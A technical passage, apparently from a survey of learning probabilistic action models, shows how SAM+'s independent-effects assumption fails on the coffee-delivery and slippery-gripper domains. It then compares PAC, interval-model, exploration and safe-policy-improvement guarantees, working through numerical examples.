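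Delivering coffee violates the other half of the independence assumption. In the original domain, the user gets the coffee with probability 0.8, the robot spills it with probability 0.1, and nothing happens with probability 0.1. The user therefore gains coffee with probability 0.8, and the robot loses it with probability 0.9. SAM+ would learn both probabilities correctly, but its model would treat the two effects as independent. It would predict that 8 per cent of deliveries leave both the robot and the user with the coffee, which never happens, and that 18 per cent end in a spill instead of 10.

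## Proofs for effects that occur together

The coffee delivery is a typical case where the assumption of independent effects fails. In *Learning Probabilistic Planning Rules*, Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling observe that an action's uncertain effects are rarely independent. An action usually either succeeds with all its effects or fails with none of them or some less desirable set.

### One pickup under the independence assumption

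When the dry slippery gripper tries to lift a block off another block, it ends up holding the block with probability 0.7, drops it on the table with probability 0.2 and leaves it where it was with probability 0.1. SAM+, which counts each literal separately, correctly learns 0.7 for "held" and 0.2 for "on the table". Its model then multiplies these probabilities as if the two effects were independent.

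| Result | Real probability | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Held | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| On the table | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| Both at once | 0 | 0.14 |

The outcome in the last row is physically impossible, and the model gives an unmoved block more than twice its true probability. In total, the model misplaces 0.28 of the probability.

The size of the error depends on the choice of fluents. In the version of this rule that Pasula and colleagues published in 2004, a pickup can change six fluents: whether the gripper holds the block, whether the gripper is empty, whether the block is clear, whether the block rests on the lower block, whether the lower block is clear, and whether the block is on the table. Multiplying six separate probabilities gives a successful lift a probability of 0.22 and assigns a total probability of 0.77 to states that never occur.

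In their 2007 simulator, Pasula and colleagues recorded mainly which object rests on which, and defined "held" as resting on nothing, so a pickup changes only two fluents, "on the lower block" and "on the table". The independent model gives 0.72 to a lift, 0.18 to a drop, 0.08 to an unmoved block and 0.02 to a block resting in both places, which misplaces only 0.04 of the probability. Leaving out fluents that follow from others can therefore limit the error, but then no single literal expresses that the gripper is empty, so SAM+ cannot learn this as a precondition.

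### Right ranges and wrong guarantees

The worst-case success probability is a valid lower bound only if the real model is in the set that SAM+ considers. Every model in that set treats an action's effects as independent, but the real pickup's effects aren't, so the real model is outside the set even when every range contains the correct probability.

Suppose the learner has 1,000 recorded pickups with the frequencies above and allows each range an error probability of 0.001. The range for "held" starts at 0.638 and the range for "on the table" at 0.138. For the goal of having the block both in the gripper and on the table, the calculated worst-case success probability is 0.638 × 0.138, or about 0.09, but the true probability is 0. More data makes this worse, because the false bound rises toward 0.14 as the ranges narrow.

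Nobody would ask for that goal, but planners do use backups, and the same error affects them. Suppose a robot carries two cups of coffee so that it can deliver one if it spills the other, but it stumbles on one walk in ten and spills both. After 10,000 walks, the range for the probability of losing each cup is 0.08 to 0.12. The independent model multiplies the two risks, so its worst-case probability of arriving with at least one cup is about 0.986, although the real probability is 0.9. A planner would prefer this to a route on which a single cup survives with probability 0.95.

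The error can also go in the cautious direction. A dropped block and an empty gripper occur together with probability 0.2, but the independent model gives the pair only 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. In general, if two literals appear with probabilities p and q, the probability that both appear can lie anywhere between max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q). The product pq always lies between these limits, but we can't tell from it which limit the true probability is closer to.

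The completeness theorem for SAM+ relies on the same lower bound, so its proof fails too.

A planner can get a valid bound from the same ranges by adding up the risks of all the literals along the plan's trajectory, as with a risk budget, instead of multiplying the chances of success. For the umbrella plan and its 2,000 realistic recordings, this lowers the guarantee only from 0.85 to 0.84. For the two cups, the chance of losing both is at most the chance of losing one, which gives a bound of 0.88. Adding risks is of little use for an action like the pickup, whose six literals have risks that add up to more than 1. A useful guarantee for such an action requires learning whole outcomes.

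### Outcomes that leave no trace

Learning outcomes is easy if all the recordings start in the same state, because the learner can count how often each next state follows. For an action with k outcomes and n recordings, the average amount of misplaced probability is at most ½√((k − 1)/n), which is 0.022 for 1,000 recordings of a pickup with three outcomes. This bound does not depend on how many fluents an outcome changes.

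Real recordings start in many different states, and when an outcome sets a literal that was already true, the recording shows no change in that literal. In the slippery gripper domain, painting a block has three outcomes. The block becomes painted with probability 0.6, the block becomes painted and the gripper wet with probability 0.1, and nothing changes with probability 0.3. Which of these changes a recording shows depends on the state before the action.

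| Before painting | What the recordings show |
|---|---|
| Block unpainted, gripper dry | painted 0.6; painted and wet 0.1; no change 0.3 |
| Block unpainted, gripper wet | painted 0.7; no change 0.3 |
| Block painted, gripper dry | wet 0.1; no change 0.9 |
| Block painted, gripper wet | no change 1 |

If the gripper was already wet in every recording, the learner can't determine how the 0.7 divides between the first two outcomes. This does no harm as long as the learned model permits painting only with a wet gripper, as SAM+'s model would, because the division makes no difference when the gripper is already wet.

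The ambiguity causes a problem when some recordings have an unpainted block and a wet gripper, and the others have a painted block and a dry gripper. SAM+ then drops both the wet gripper and the painted block as preconditions, since each was false in some recording. The learned model therefore permits painting when the block is unpainted and the gripper is dry, though no recording contains that state.

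The real list of outcomes and at least one other fit these recordings equally well. The other has "painted" alone with probability 0.7, "wet" alone with probability 0.1 and no change with probability 0.2. More recordings of the same two kinds cannot distinguish the two lists. If the goal is a painted block and a dry gripper, the real list gives a success probability of 0.6 and the other gives 0.7. The independent model gives 0.63. SAM+'s guarantee approaches 0.63 as data accumulate, so the guarantee ends up above the real 0.6. Without further assumptions, a learner can only forbid the action in this state or allow for any success probability from 0.6 to 0.7.

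Seeing every pair of literals change from a common starting point isn't enough either. For example, an action on three coins might have four equally likely outcomes: it turns the first and second to heads, turns the first and third to heads, turns the second and third to heads, or does nothing. When any one coin already shows heads, the other two behave exactly like independent fair coins. A learner that saw only such cases would conclude that the action flips three independent coins. It would then predict three heads one time in eight from a start with three tails, though the action never produces that result.

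The problem is much easier for a learner that already knows the outcomes. In the paint example, the wet-gripper recordings show that the first two outcomes have a total probability of 0.7, and the painted-block recordings show that the second has a probability of 0.1, so the first must have 0.6. *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (2012) presents an efficient method, with a guarantee, that uses regression to combine evidence about the same probabilities from different starting states. In its test, set in a simulated world of painting and polishing, the learner was given every action's preconditions and effects and had to learn only the probabilities.

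### Finding the shortest list of outcomes

Pasula and colleagues argue that finding the best set of outcomes is NP-hard even when the learner only has to find the shortest list of outcomes that explains every recording.

Their argument starts from set cover, a problem known to be hard. Given a collection of subsets, the task is to choose the fewest that together contain every element of a set. Each element becomes a recording, and each subset becomes an outcome that explains the recordings of its elements.

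The sketch doesn't specify the states before the action, and no choice of them works for every collection of subsets. An outcome explains a recording if it contains every literal that newly appeared and none that is absent afterwards. So if each pair of the recordings A, B and C can share an outcome, one outcome explains all three. But a set cover problem with the subsets {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C} needs two of them, while the corresponding recordings need only one outcome.

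The conclusion is still correct, because a reduction from a different hard problem works. That problem is to divide a network of points, some of them linked, into the fewest groups in which every point is linked to every other. Each point gets its own fluent and its own recording. In a point's recording, its own fluent changes from false to true, the fluents of the points linked to it are true before and after, and all other fluents are false before and after. Two recordings can share an outcome exactly when their points are linked, so the smallest number of outcomes equals the smallest number of groups. Deciding whether three groups are enough is already NP-complete, so the learning problem remains hard even for actions with only three outcomes.

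Practical learners therefore look for a good list instead of the shortest one. Pasula and colleagues search greedily. *Learning MDP Action Models Via Discrete Mixture Trees* describes each random effect as a mixture of deterministic functions. Its algorithm picks the functions by greedy set cover, repeatedly adding the one that explains the most remaining recordings.

The hardness result concerns the shortest list for an arbitrary set of recordings. A planner needs accurate predictions, which a learner may be able to make with a longer list or no list.

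### Learning a distribution without learning its parts

*Beyond the Low-Degree Algorithm* (Chen and Moitra, 2019), a learning theory paper, shows this separation for mixtures of subcubes. A subcube is the set of all states in which some fluents have fixed values and the rest are free. Sampling from a mixture means picking one of k subcubes according to fixed weights, then setting each free fluent by a fair coin toss.

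Painting produces such a mixture if we start from a random state in which "painted" and "wet" are each true half the time. The first outcome (weight 0.6) fixes "painted" and leaves "wet" free, the second (0.1) fixes both, and the third (0.3) leaves both free.

A quite different action gives the same distribution over next states: painted and wet with probability 0.4, painted and dry with probability 0.3, and no change with probability 0.3. Half of the "painted" outcome's results have a wet gripper anyway, so moving 0.3 of the weight from one outcome to the other doesn't change this distribution. No amount of data on the next states can recover the original parts, so Chen and Moitra ask only for a distribution close to the true one.

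They give an algorithm that finds one in time n^O(log k), where n is the number of fluents. For a fixed k, the number of samples grows only polynomially in (log n)/ε, where ε is how much probability may be misplaced. The answer may use more than k subcubes.

The algorithm relies on a proof that the distribution is completely determined by how often groups of up to 2 log₂ k fluents are true together, where k is the number of subcubes. For eight subcubes, groups of up to six are enough, however many fluents there are. The three-coin action above shows why pairs are not enough.

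From these frequencies the algorithm works out the hidden structure in steps:

1. For any group of fluents, each subcube has a probability that all of them are true, which gives the group a list of k hidden numbers. The algorithm looks for a small collection of groups whose lists can be combined to produce the list of every other group.
2. It can't see the lists. For two groups without a common fluent, however, it can measure how often both are entirely true, which equals the weighted sum, over the subcubes, of the products of their hidden numbers. Enough of these sums can prove that a new group adds something to the collection.
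3. Sometimes the collection is incomplete but no test can prove that any group would add to it. Chen and Moitra show that in this case there is a small set of fluents whose values, once fixed together with those already in the collection, leave a mixture of fewer subcubes. The algorithm finds this set and starts again on the simpler mixtures.

The constants hidden in these bounds are on the order of k^(k³), which is 256 for two subcubes and 7.6 trillion for three. Chen and Moitra did not try to reduce them.

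The problem also becomes much harder if the fluents in each part may have any probability instead of 0, ½ or 1. An example is an action whose effects are independent given the wind, with different probabilities on calm and windy days, when no fluent records the wind. Chen and Moitra construct different mixtures of this kind that agree on every group of up to about √k fluents. They prove that a learner that uses only approximate averages needs n^Ω(√k) of them to reach high accuracy.

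Learning an action differs from learning a mixture of subcubes in two ways. The learner sees the state before the action as well as the one after, which can resolve ambiguities. For example, if the gripper is dry before painting, the first of the two actions above wets it 10 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent. But the states in real recordings are not spread evenly, and the demonstrator may never visit the states that distinguish two actions.

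### A guarantee for a few outcomes of any size

Deng and Juba prove a guarantee for action models without assuming that effects are independent. They assume instead that each action has few possible outcomes, where an outcome is a set of effects that may set any number of fluents. If the number of outcomes per action is at most a constant, the time and the number of recordings that their algorithm needs grow polynomially.

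This is weaker than polynomial growth in the number of outcomes, because the exponent can depend on that number. For example, a running time of |F|^k would satisfy it. With 100 fluents, that is 10,000 steps for two outcomes and 10²⁰ for ten.

Like SAM+, the algorithm learns offline from example trajectories. It guarantees that the learned model permits an action only in states where its description of the dynamics is approximately accurate, since exact accuracy isn't possible when effects are random. Any guarantee of this type has to restrict the states somehow. In the paint example, two kinds of recording left a third kind of state where several predictions were equally well supported. The restriction also limits the planner, but the approximate-completeness guarantee ensures that, with high probability, the model still allows plans for goals like those in the examples.

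The first version, presented at a 2023 workshop, described the class as capturing "the benchmark domains used in stochastic planning", while the 2026 version claims "many benchmark domains". The original coffee delivery domain belongs to the class, with three outcomes. The slippery gripper domain also belongs if lifting with a wet gripper and lifting with a dry one count as separate actions, since no action there has more than three outcomes. Walking in the trucks and drivers domain is a harder case, because the number of places where a lost driver may end up grows with the map, and a toppling stack of blocks is harder still.

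The coin actions that Pasula and colleagues used to test their search show how this class differs from the one that SAM+ covers.

| Action on n coins | Outcomes | Independent effects | Number of outcomes stays constant as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn all coins to heads or all to tails | 2 | no | yes |
| Pick one coin at random and flip it | 2n | no | no |
| Flip every coin separately | 2ⁿ | yes | no |

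SAM+ and the polynomial bound of Deng and Juba cover different classes of problems, and neither class contains the other. SAM+ handles a thousand separate coins but fails on two coupled ones. The polynomial bound covers a thousand coupled coins but not a growing number of separate ones.

Many actions mix both patterns. A robot that carries a tray through the rain may drop everything on it or nothing, and may separately get wet. Juba and Stern suggested in 2022 that SAM+ could treat a small set of dependent fluents as a single variable with many values. This works if someone knows beforehand which fluents belong together and each set is small. Twenty coupled coins would need a variable with about a million values, although the action has only two outcomes. Juba and Stern also note that learning which fluents depend on which is hard in general.

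They left open whether a learner can efficiently handle products of small-support distributions, in which an action makes several independent draws, each from its own short list. The 2026 guarantee does not settle this because its condition applies to the action's whole list of outcomes. For example, an action that flips ten separate pairs of coupled coins makes ten draws with two results each, but its whole list has 1,024 outcomes.

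## Other guarantees for learned probabilities, proved and tested

SAM+ and the algorithm of Deng and Juba learn from recordings that somebody else made, and their guarantees concern the learned model. Other guarantees limit how often a learner fails while it tries things out, or compare its policy with the one that produced the data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) surveys such guarantees and sorts them by the situations the data cover, the structure of the problem and the learner's objective. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the result is close to the truth with high probability.

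### Learners with a limited number of failures

When some failures are acceptable, as they are for a robot in a simulator, a learner can try actions whose effects it doesn't know. In *Autonomous Learning of Action Models for Planning* (2011), Mehta, Tadepalli and Fern proved that such a learner can keep the total number of faulty plans below a polynomial in the size of the domain if actions are deterministic.

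Their learner starts with a model that allows too much because it lists every possible rule, for example "leaving with an umbrella makes the robot wet" and "leaving with an umbrella changes only the location". Where several rules apply, the planner may assume whichever outcome helps it reach the goal. As soon as a step of the executed plan turns out differently from the prediction, the learner deletes every rule that allows the wrong prediction. True rules never make a wrong prediction, so they are never deleted, and the planner can always find a plan if one exists.

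Each faulty plan makes the learner delete at least one rule, so there can't be more faulty plans than rules. Suppose each rule mentions at most three fluents. A rule can require a fluent to be true, require it to be false or ignore it, both before and after the action, which gives nine combinations per fluent. The coffee domain then has 8,145 possible rules per action and 57,015 for its seven actions. The learner would fail far fewer times than that, since one failure usually makes it delete many rules.

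This method fails when effects are random. If the planner assumes that the robot stays dry without an umbrella and the robot gets wet, the learner deletes the "stays dry" rule. The next plan assumes that the robot gets wet, and if it stays dry, the learner deletes that rule too. The planner then has no rule for the exit and treats it as impossible.

The bound also does not limit when the failures happen. A learner that has worked well for a year may still fail on an unfamiliar problem, and Mehta and colleagues recommend this approach only where users can tolerate mistakes. In a second version, the learner sets its own goals. It seeks states where its model still makes two different predictions, and it finishes after a polynomial number of planning attempts. This version assumes that the robot can always get back to where it was, which excludes actions that break something permanently.

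### Learners that abstain

The "knows what it knows" framework, which Li, Littman and Walsh proposed in 2008, also suits random effects. The learner must either predict accurately or abstain, and it may abstain only a limited number of times. An exploring robot can seek out the cases where its learner abstains.

Walsh and colleagues' 2009 regression method estimates outcome probabilities for a learner that already knows the possible outcomes. As in the paint example, the learner can find the probability of one outcome by subtracting one estimate from another. If each estimate has a margin of 0.02, the difference has a margin of up to 0.04. The learner abstains where no combination of recorded states gives the answer.

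Mehta and colleagues prove that requiring a learner to abstain when unsure is more restrictive than allowing optimistic mistakes. Suppose an action works if at least one of n conditions holds. An optimistic learner assumes that the action always works, and a single failure reveals every condition that matters, because all of them must have been false. A learner that isn't allowed to guess can face exponentially many new combinations in which the action works, and none of them rules out that it always works.

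In 2012, Lang and colleagues extended exploration to relational rules, so that trying an action on one block also counts as experience with similar blocks.

### The combination lock

Without the limit on the number of fluents per rule, exploration can take exponentially many trials. Mehta and colleagues compare this to guessing an unknown password. Suppose a door opens only if all 20 of its switches are in the right position. A failed attempt doesn't show which switches were wrong, so it rules out only one of the 1,048,576 settings. No strategy is faster than trying the settings one by one, which takes about 524,000 attempts on average, or six days at one attempt per second.

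Random effects make this worse. If the door sticks one time in ten even with the right setting, one failure no longer rules a setting out. The learner has to try each setting three times to reduce the chance of missing the right one to 0.001.

The problem is easy if only two of the switches matter. Eight well-chosen settings include every combination of positions for every pair of switches, so at least one opens the door.

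A demonstration solves the problem without any such limit. Given one recording of somebody opening the door, SAM and SAM+ treat the recorded position of every switch as a precondition. Some of these preconditions may be unnecessary, but a planner can still open the door by setting the switches as recorded.

The lock doesn't contradict the well-known proofs that exploration is efficient, because their bounds on the experience needed are polynomial in the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of switches. *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, an annotated list of early results, traces how the bound fell from the order of S²A to SA, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions per state. SA is 224 for the coffee robot, but the door has more than a million states.

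Some problems are hard only if the robot explores carelessly. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) uses a chain of 30 states with three actions, which move the robot one state forward with probabilities 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05 and otherwise send it back to the start. A robot that picks actions at random advances half the time and needs about a billion steps on average to reach the end, while the best policy needs 69. Unlike the door, the chain gives feedback after every step, so a learner that keeps counts can find the best action in one state after another. The paper's learners that use interval models solved the chain, two of them within about 100 runs.

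### An exploring learner in practice

*Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning* (Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues, 2026) presents NOAM, a learner that keeps both a safe and an optimistic model of deterministic actions that also change quantities such as fuel. For each new problem, NOAM plans with the safe model first and tries the optimistic model if that fails. If neither solves the problem, it explores, preferring actions whose success it cannot yet predict, until it has made 100 successful steps or 50,000 failed attempts.

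Mordoch and colleagues trained both models on 80 problems in each of nine domains, tested them on 20 new problems, and averaged the results over five splits of the data. The table gives the results for four of the domains as percentages of the test problems.

| Domain | Solved with the safe model | Solved with the optimistic model | Optimistic plans that failed in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverlog (deliveries) | 53 | 100 | 0 |
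| Satellite | 24 | 71 | 2 |
| Sailing | 71 | 63 | 17 |
| Pogo (crafting in Minecraft) | 81 | 24 | 76 |

No plan from the safe model contained an action that turned out to be impossible. Nearly all its failures were time-outs or problems for which the planner found no plan. The exception was the Farmland domain, where numeric imprecision made the plan miss a numeric goal in 4 per cent of problems. The optimistic model solved at least as many problems as the safe model in five of the nine domains, but it can do very badly, as it did in Pogo.

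The safe model's preconditions can keep a wrongly learned effect from causing wrong predictions. In training, the robot crafted sticks only when it had none, so both models learned that crafting sets the number of sticks to four, when it actually adds four. The safe model also learned "no sticks" as a precondition, and its prediction is correct whenever that holds. The optimistic model dropped the precondition, so it predicted wrong quantities when the robot already had sticks.

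The learner also learns little from executing the safe model's plans during training, because they contain only actions that are certain to work. In the Rovers domain, a variant that always used the optimistic model solved 66 per cent of the training problems, compared with 56 per cent for NOAM.

Mordoch and colleagues prove that the safe model's preconditions on quantities are as permissive as safety allows, but do not bound the number of failures. They note that no fixed number of observations guarantees perfect preconditions when quantities can take infinitely many values.

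### Interval models tested on known systems

Most researchers who learn interval models with a range for each next state assume that the learner knows which next states are possible. Kueffner and colleagues explain why this matters for policies that may run forever. Suppose a robot tosses a coin until it shows heads. The robot eventually succeeds with probability 1 if heads has any positive probability, and never succeeds otherwise, but it can't distinguish the two cases after any finite number of tails. SAM+ doesn't need a list of next states, but it has a similar problem. If a literal has never appeared, the lower end of its range is 0, so the worst-case probability of success from trying forever is also 0. Once the lower end is above 0, that probability jumps to 1.

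Suilen and colleagues tested learned interval models in six small domains, including the chain, and repeated each experiment 100 times. As the data grew, they computed the policy with the best worst-case performance and compared the model's forecast with the policy's real performance. The policy usually met or exceeded the interval model's forecast. Models with a single estimate for each probability were particularly prone to overestimating performance. In a betting game with a 0.2 chance of winning each bet, these estimates also led to a worse policy, and the learner took almost 10,000 runs to recover.

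The paper does not report how often the ranges contained the real probabilities. The ranges that led to the best policies soonest come from a Bayesian update, which does not guarantee that they contain the real probabilities. With the settings in the experiments, k changes in n chances give a range from about k/(n + 10) to (k + 10)/(n + 10) after a single update. This range narrows like 1/n, while the typical error of an observed frequency shrinks only like 1/√n. When the real probability is 0.9, the range contains it in about 70 per cent of samples after 100 chances, and in about 14 per cent after 10,000. Meggendorfer and colleagues also note that ranges of this type rule out a PAC guarantee. They can still lead to good policies, since a slightly wrong probability rarely changes which action is best.

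Suilen and colleagues also tested ranges from Hoeffding's inequality, which are meant to carry a guarantee. To cover the whole model, the learner should divide the allowed error probability by the number of transitions, but the printed formula divides the width of the range instead. In their grid domain, with 1,450 transitions, 100 tries of an action and an allowed error of 0.01, the correct half-width is 0.25, but the printed formula gives 0.0001. If the program follows the printed formula, its ranges have no guarantee either. The ranges are also centred on an estimate that a prior pulls towards equal probabilities, whereas Hoeffding's inequality applies to the observed frequency. Kueffner and colleagues criticise this method and five others for using the full error probability again at every update.

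A correctly computed Hoeffding range is wider than necessary, so it misses the real probability much less often than the user allowed. With 100 chances and an allowed error of 5 per cent, it misses a real probability of 0.5 in about 0.7 per cent of samples and a real probability of 0.9 in about 0.004 per cent.

### What sharper bounds save

Meggendorfer and colleagues measured how much data a learner saves by replacing Hoeffding's inequality and using the structure of the model. They calculated how many samples each method needs in the worst case to reach a given precision, then divided the standard method's number by the improved method's. The table shows these ratios for their test models, most of which come from a standard benchmark collection.

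| Change | Least | Average | Greatest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson interval | 1.20 | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| Wilson interval with a correction for small samples | 1.20 | 1.29 | 1.44 |
| Merging chains of steps | 1.00 | 1.23 | 2.01 |
| All changes that ignore the goal | 1.22 | 1.75 | 3.09 |
| All changes, including those for one goal | 1.60 | 90.59 | 1,578.88 |

The binomial intervals in the first two rows need between a sixth and a third less data than Hoeffding's inequality. These figures allow for a probability of one half, where Hoeffding's inequality is tightest. The reduction is larger for probabilities near 0 or 1, as it was for the coffee robot's wet exits.

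Merging replaces two consecutive steps with one, so the learner estimates one probability instead of two. This is valid as long as the goal does not lie inside the merged chain.

The learner saves the most work by ignoring whatever cannot affect one particular goal. For example, if an action in some state is certain to reach the goal, the learner doesn't need to know anything about the other actions in that state. But if the user later changes the goal, the probabilities that the learner skipped may matter.

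Meggendorfer and colleagues also compared the methods on simulated data. They measured the precision of the standard method on a set of samples, then counted how many of those samples the improved method needed to match it. The improved method needed 2 to 134 times fewer samples, and over 10 times fewer in six of the nine models. In one model of the Zeroconf network protocol, it needed 455 samples instead of 61,140.

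Sound ranges need not require more data than unsound ones. Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods on benchmark models, in a setting where the learner gathers data until its estimate of the success probability is precise enough. Their best method, which tests a whole distribution over next states at once, needed 1.3 times as many samples, on average, as the best method for each model, compared with 50 times for the only earlier sound method they know of. The earlier method's original program did not divide the confidence properly, so they wrote a corrected version for the comparison.

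In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), guarantees from an interval model became much more conservative on a larger version of a grid task, while a direct bound on the policy's performance stayed close to the measured results. The paper attributes the loss to dividing the confidence among more transitions. That can explain only part of it, because going from 1,000 to 100,000 transitions with an overall error of 0.01 widens a Hoeffding interval by just 17 per cent if the number of samples per transition stays the same. Most of the loss probably comes from fewer samples per transition and from longer routes.

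### Probabilities that share a cause

A learner can use data better if it knows that several probabilities depend on the same unknown quantity. SAM+ uses the simplest case, in which a literal has the same probability in every state where it is absent. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) allows more general relations between the probabilities.

One of their examples is a Mars rover that communicates through two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, its chance of getting through is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂. The learner is given the weights v₁ and v₂ but not the reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂. Suppose the rover uses only the first channel at one position, where the recordings give a range of 0.8 to 0.9 for its chance of getting through. At another position both weights are one half, and the range is 0.6 to 0.7. The second channel's reliability must then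 lie between 2 × 0.6 − 0.9 = 0.3 and 2 × 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.6. This range applies wherever the rover uses only the second channel, even if it has never visited such a position. In the experiments of Schnitzer and colleagues, this approach gave substantially tighter models than computing each range separately.

It can also expose a wrong assumption. If no values of the unknown quantities fit all the ranges, either the sample was unlucky or the assumed relation is false. If the relation is true, this happens with probability at most δ.

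SAM+ could use the same check to test its assumption. Suppose the slippery gripper lifts a block in 630 of 900 attempts when dry and in 33 of 100 when wet. If each range is allowed a 0.001 probability of error, the dry range is 0.64 to 0.76 and the wet range is 0.14 to 0.52. They don't overlap, so a single probability for both cases is almost certainly wrong. SAM+ pools all 1,000 attempts without giving a warning.

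*Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) is close to SAM+ in another way. Its learner estimates probability ranges for separate parts of the state and gives a high-confidence lower bound on the policy's real performance. In its experiments, this took less data than learning ranges for whole states.

### Keeping to the demonstrator where data are thin

Some learners guarantee a policy at most slightly worse than the one that produced the data, which researchers call safe policy improvement. In 2019, Laroche and colleagues proposed that the new policy should copy the old one wherever data is scarce.

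For example, suppose the office has a third exit. The recordings contain 40 trips through the front exit (90 per cent stayed dry), 1,000 through the side exit (85 per cent) and 500 through the back exit (95 per cent). If the learner may change only choices with at least 100 recordings, it keeps using the front exit on 2.6 per cent of trips, as the demonstrator did, and moves all the side-exit trips to the back exit. The chance of staying dry rises from 0.88 to about 0.95 if the observed frequencies are right. A maximin planner would use the back exit every time.

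Copying the demonstrator is more useful later in a run. Suppose the demonstrator crosses a courtyard after some exits, which happens only five times in the recordings. SAM+ gives the crossing very wide probability ranges, so a worst-case planner treats it almost as a failure. A policy that copies the demonstrator doesn't need the crossing's probabilities, because the share of runs that succeeded after the back exit already includes the runs that crossed the courtyard.

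The guarantee follows from comparing one choice at a time. For each state and action, take the probability of success if the robot takes that action once and then behaves like the demonstrator. If every new choice has a higher value than the demonstrator's own average in that state, the new policy succeeds at least as often. If the learner overrates each new choice by up to ε and a run contains at most L of them, then

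success probability of the new policy ≥ success probability of the demonstrator − Lε

The learner therefore has to estimate only the choices it changes. But it must be able to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour in all other states, whereas SAM+ does not need to know why the demonstrator chose an action.

Wienhöft and colleagues improved the bounds for this approach in 2023. According to Meggendorfer and colleagues, this work showed that a common way of bounding the error of a whole distribution scales badly with the number of possible next states, and that transforming the model to reduce this number helps. The standard bound, the Weissman inequality, scales badly because it allows for 2ᵏ − 2 ways for a distribution over k next states to be wrong. To limit the summed error over all next states to 0.1, with an error probability of 0.001, it requires about 1,500 samples for two next states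 and about 143,000 for 1,024. Splitting an action into a series of two-way steps avoids most of this growth.

### What a fixed data set cannot show

Finding the best policy, rather than only matching the demonstrator, can take a very large amount of data, even when the recordings include everything that the best policy does. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) prove this in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*. Their result holds even when the learner also has a list of only four candidates for the function that gives the true value of each action in each state.

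In their construction, the robot first chooses between two actions. One gives a reward with probability ½ and leads to a random room in group A. The other gives a reward with probability ½ + Δ and leads to a random room in group B. All group A rooms lead to one final state and all group B rooms to another, and the robot collects its last reward in whichever final state it reaches. The data contain only single transitions, so no record connects the first action to the final state.

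A learner has two ways of finding the better action. It can compare the rewards, which takes about 1/Δ² samples. Or it can look for a room that appears both in a transition out of the first state and in a transition to a final state. By the argument behind the birthday paradox, that takes about √S samples, where S is the number of states. With a million rooms and Δ = 0.01, the comparison takes about 10,000 samples and the search about 1,000. To come within ε of the best policy, Liu and colleagues prove that a learner needs at least on the order of

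(1/ε) · min(√S, 1/Δ²)

samples. Whole trajectories help only when they are short, since a similar bound for trajectories replaces the minimum with min(2ᴴ, √S, 1/Δ²), where H is the number of steps, and divides by a polynomial in H.

SAM+ avoids this difficulty by making stronger assumptions. If a fluent records which group each room belongs to, and the rooms are otherwise alike, SAM+ can pool them, so the number of rooms no longer matters. Its completeness theorem also compares the learned policy with the demonstrator's policy instead of the best policy.

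### New goals

A learned range for a probability remains valid when the goal changes. Kueffner and colleagues give one confidence statement that covers every possible assignment of values to the next states, and so every goal. But the data may be a poor fit for the new goal. Suilen and colleagues, for example, sample only along routes to the target and restart the run when the target is out of reach. If the goal changed, their ranges would still be valid in the places that matter for the new goal, but they might be as wide as they were at the start.

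With the learner of Mehta and colleagues, the user declares the possible goals in advance, and the model needs to contain only enough to reach them. A model of a map, for example, needs only a network of streets that connects every pair of places without loops. It can still be used to plan a route to a new destination on the network. But it may contain no plan for a goal such as avoiding a certain bridge, even though a detour exists, so the learner can miss a solution without making any false prediction.

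Mordoch and colleagues compared NOAM with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that learns a policy without an action model. They used two crafting domains in which every problem has the same number of objects, because PPO needs fixed-size inputs. PPO solved 61 per cent of the test problems in one domain and 1 per cent in the other, compared with 96 and 81 per cent for NOAM's safe model. A planner can also use NOAM's model for a different goal or a different number of objects without further training.

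Safe policy improvement is the guarantee most closely tied to one goal. The learner can evaluate old recordings for a new goal, but the guarantee then compares the new policy with someone who was pursuing a different one. Suppose an operator has only delivered parcels to the north of a town, and a user now wants one delivered to the south. The operator's success rate for this goal is 0, so a policy that never delivers the parcel satisfies the guarantee. SAM+ can give a stronger guarantee if the route south consists of five stretches of road that the operator has driven 1,000 times each on other trips without a breakdown. With an allowed error of 0.001 for each range, the probability of a breakdown is at most 0.0069 per stretch. If breakdowns are the only risk, the planner can guarantee a success probability of 0.966 for the delivery to the south.
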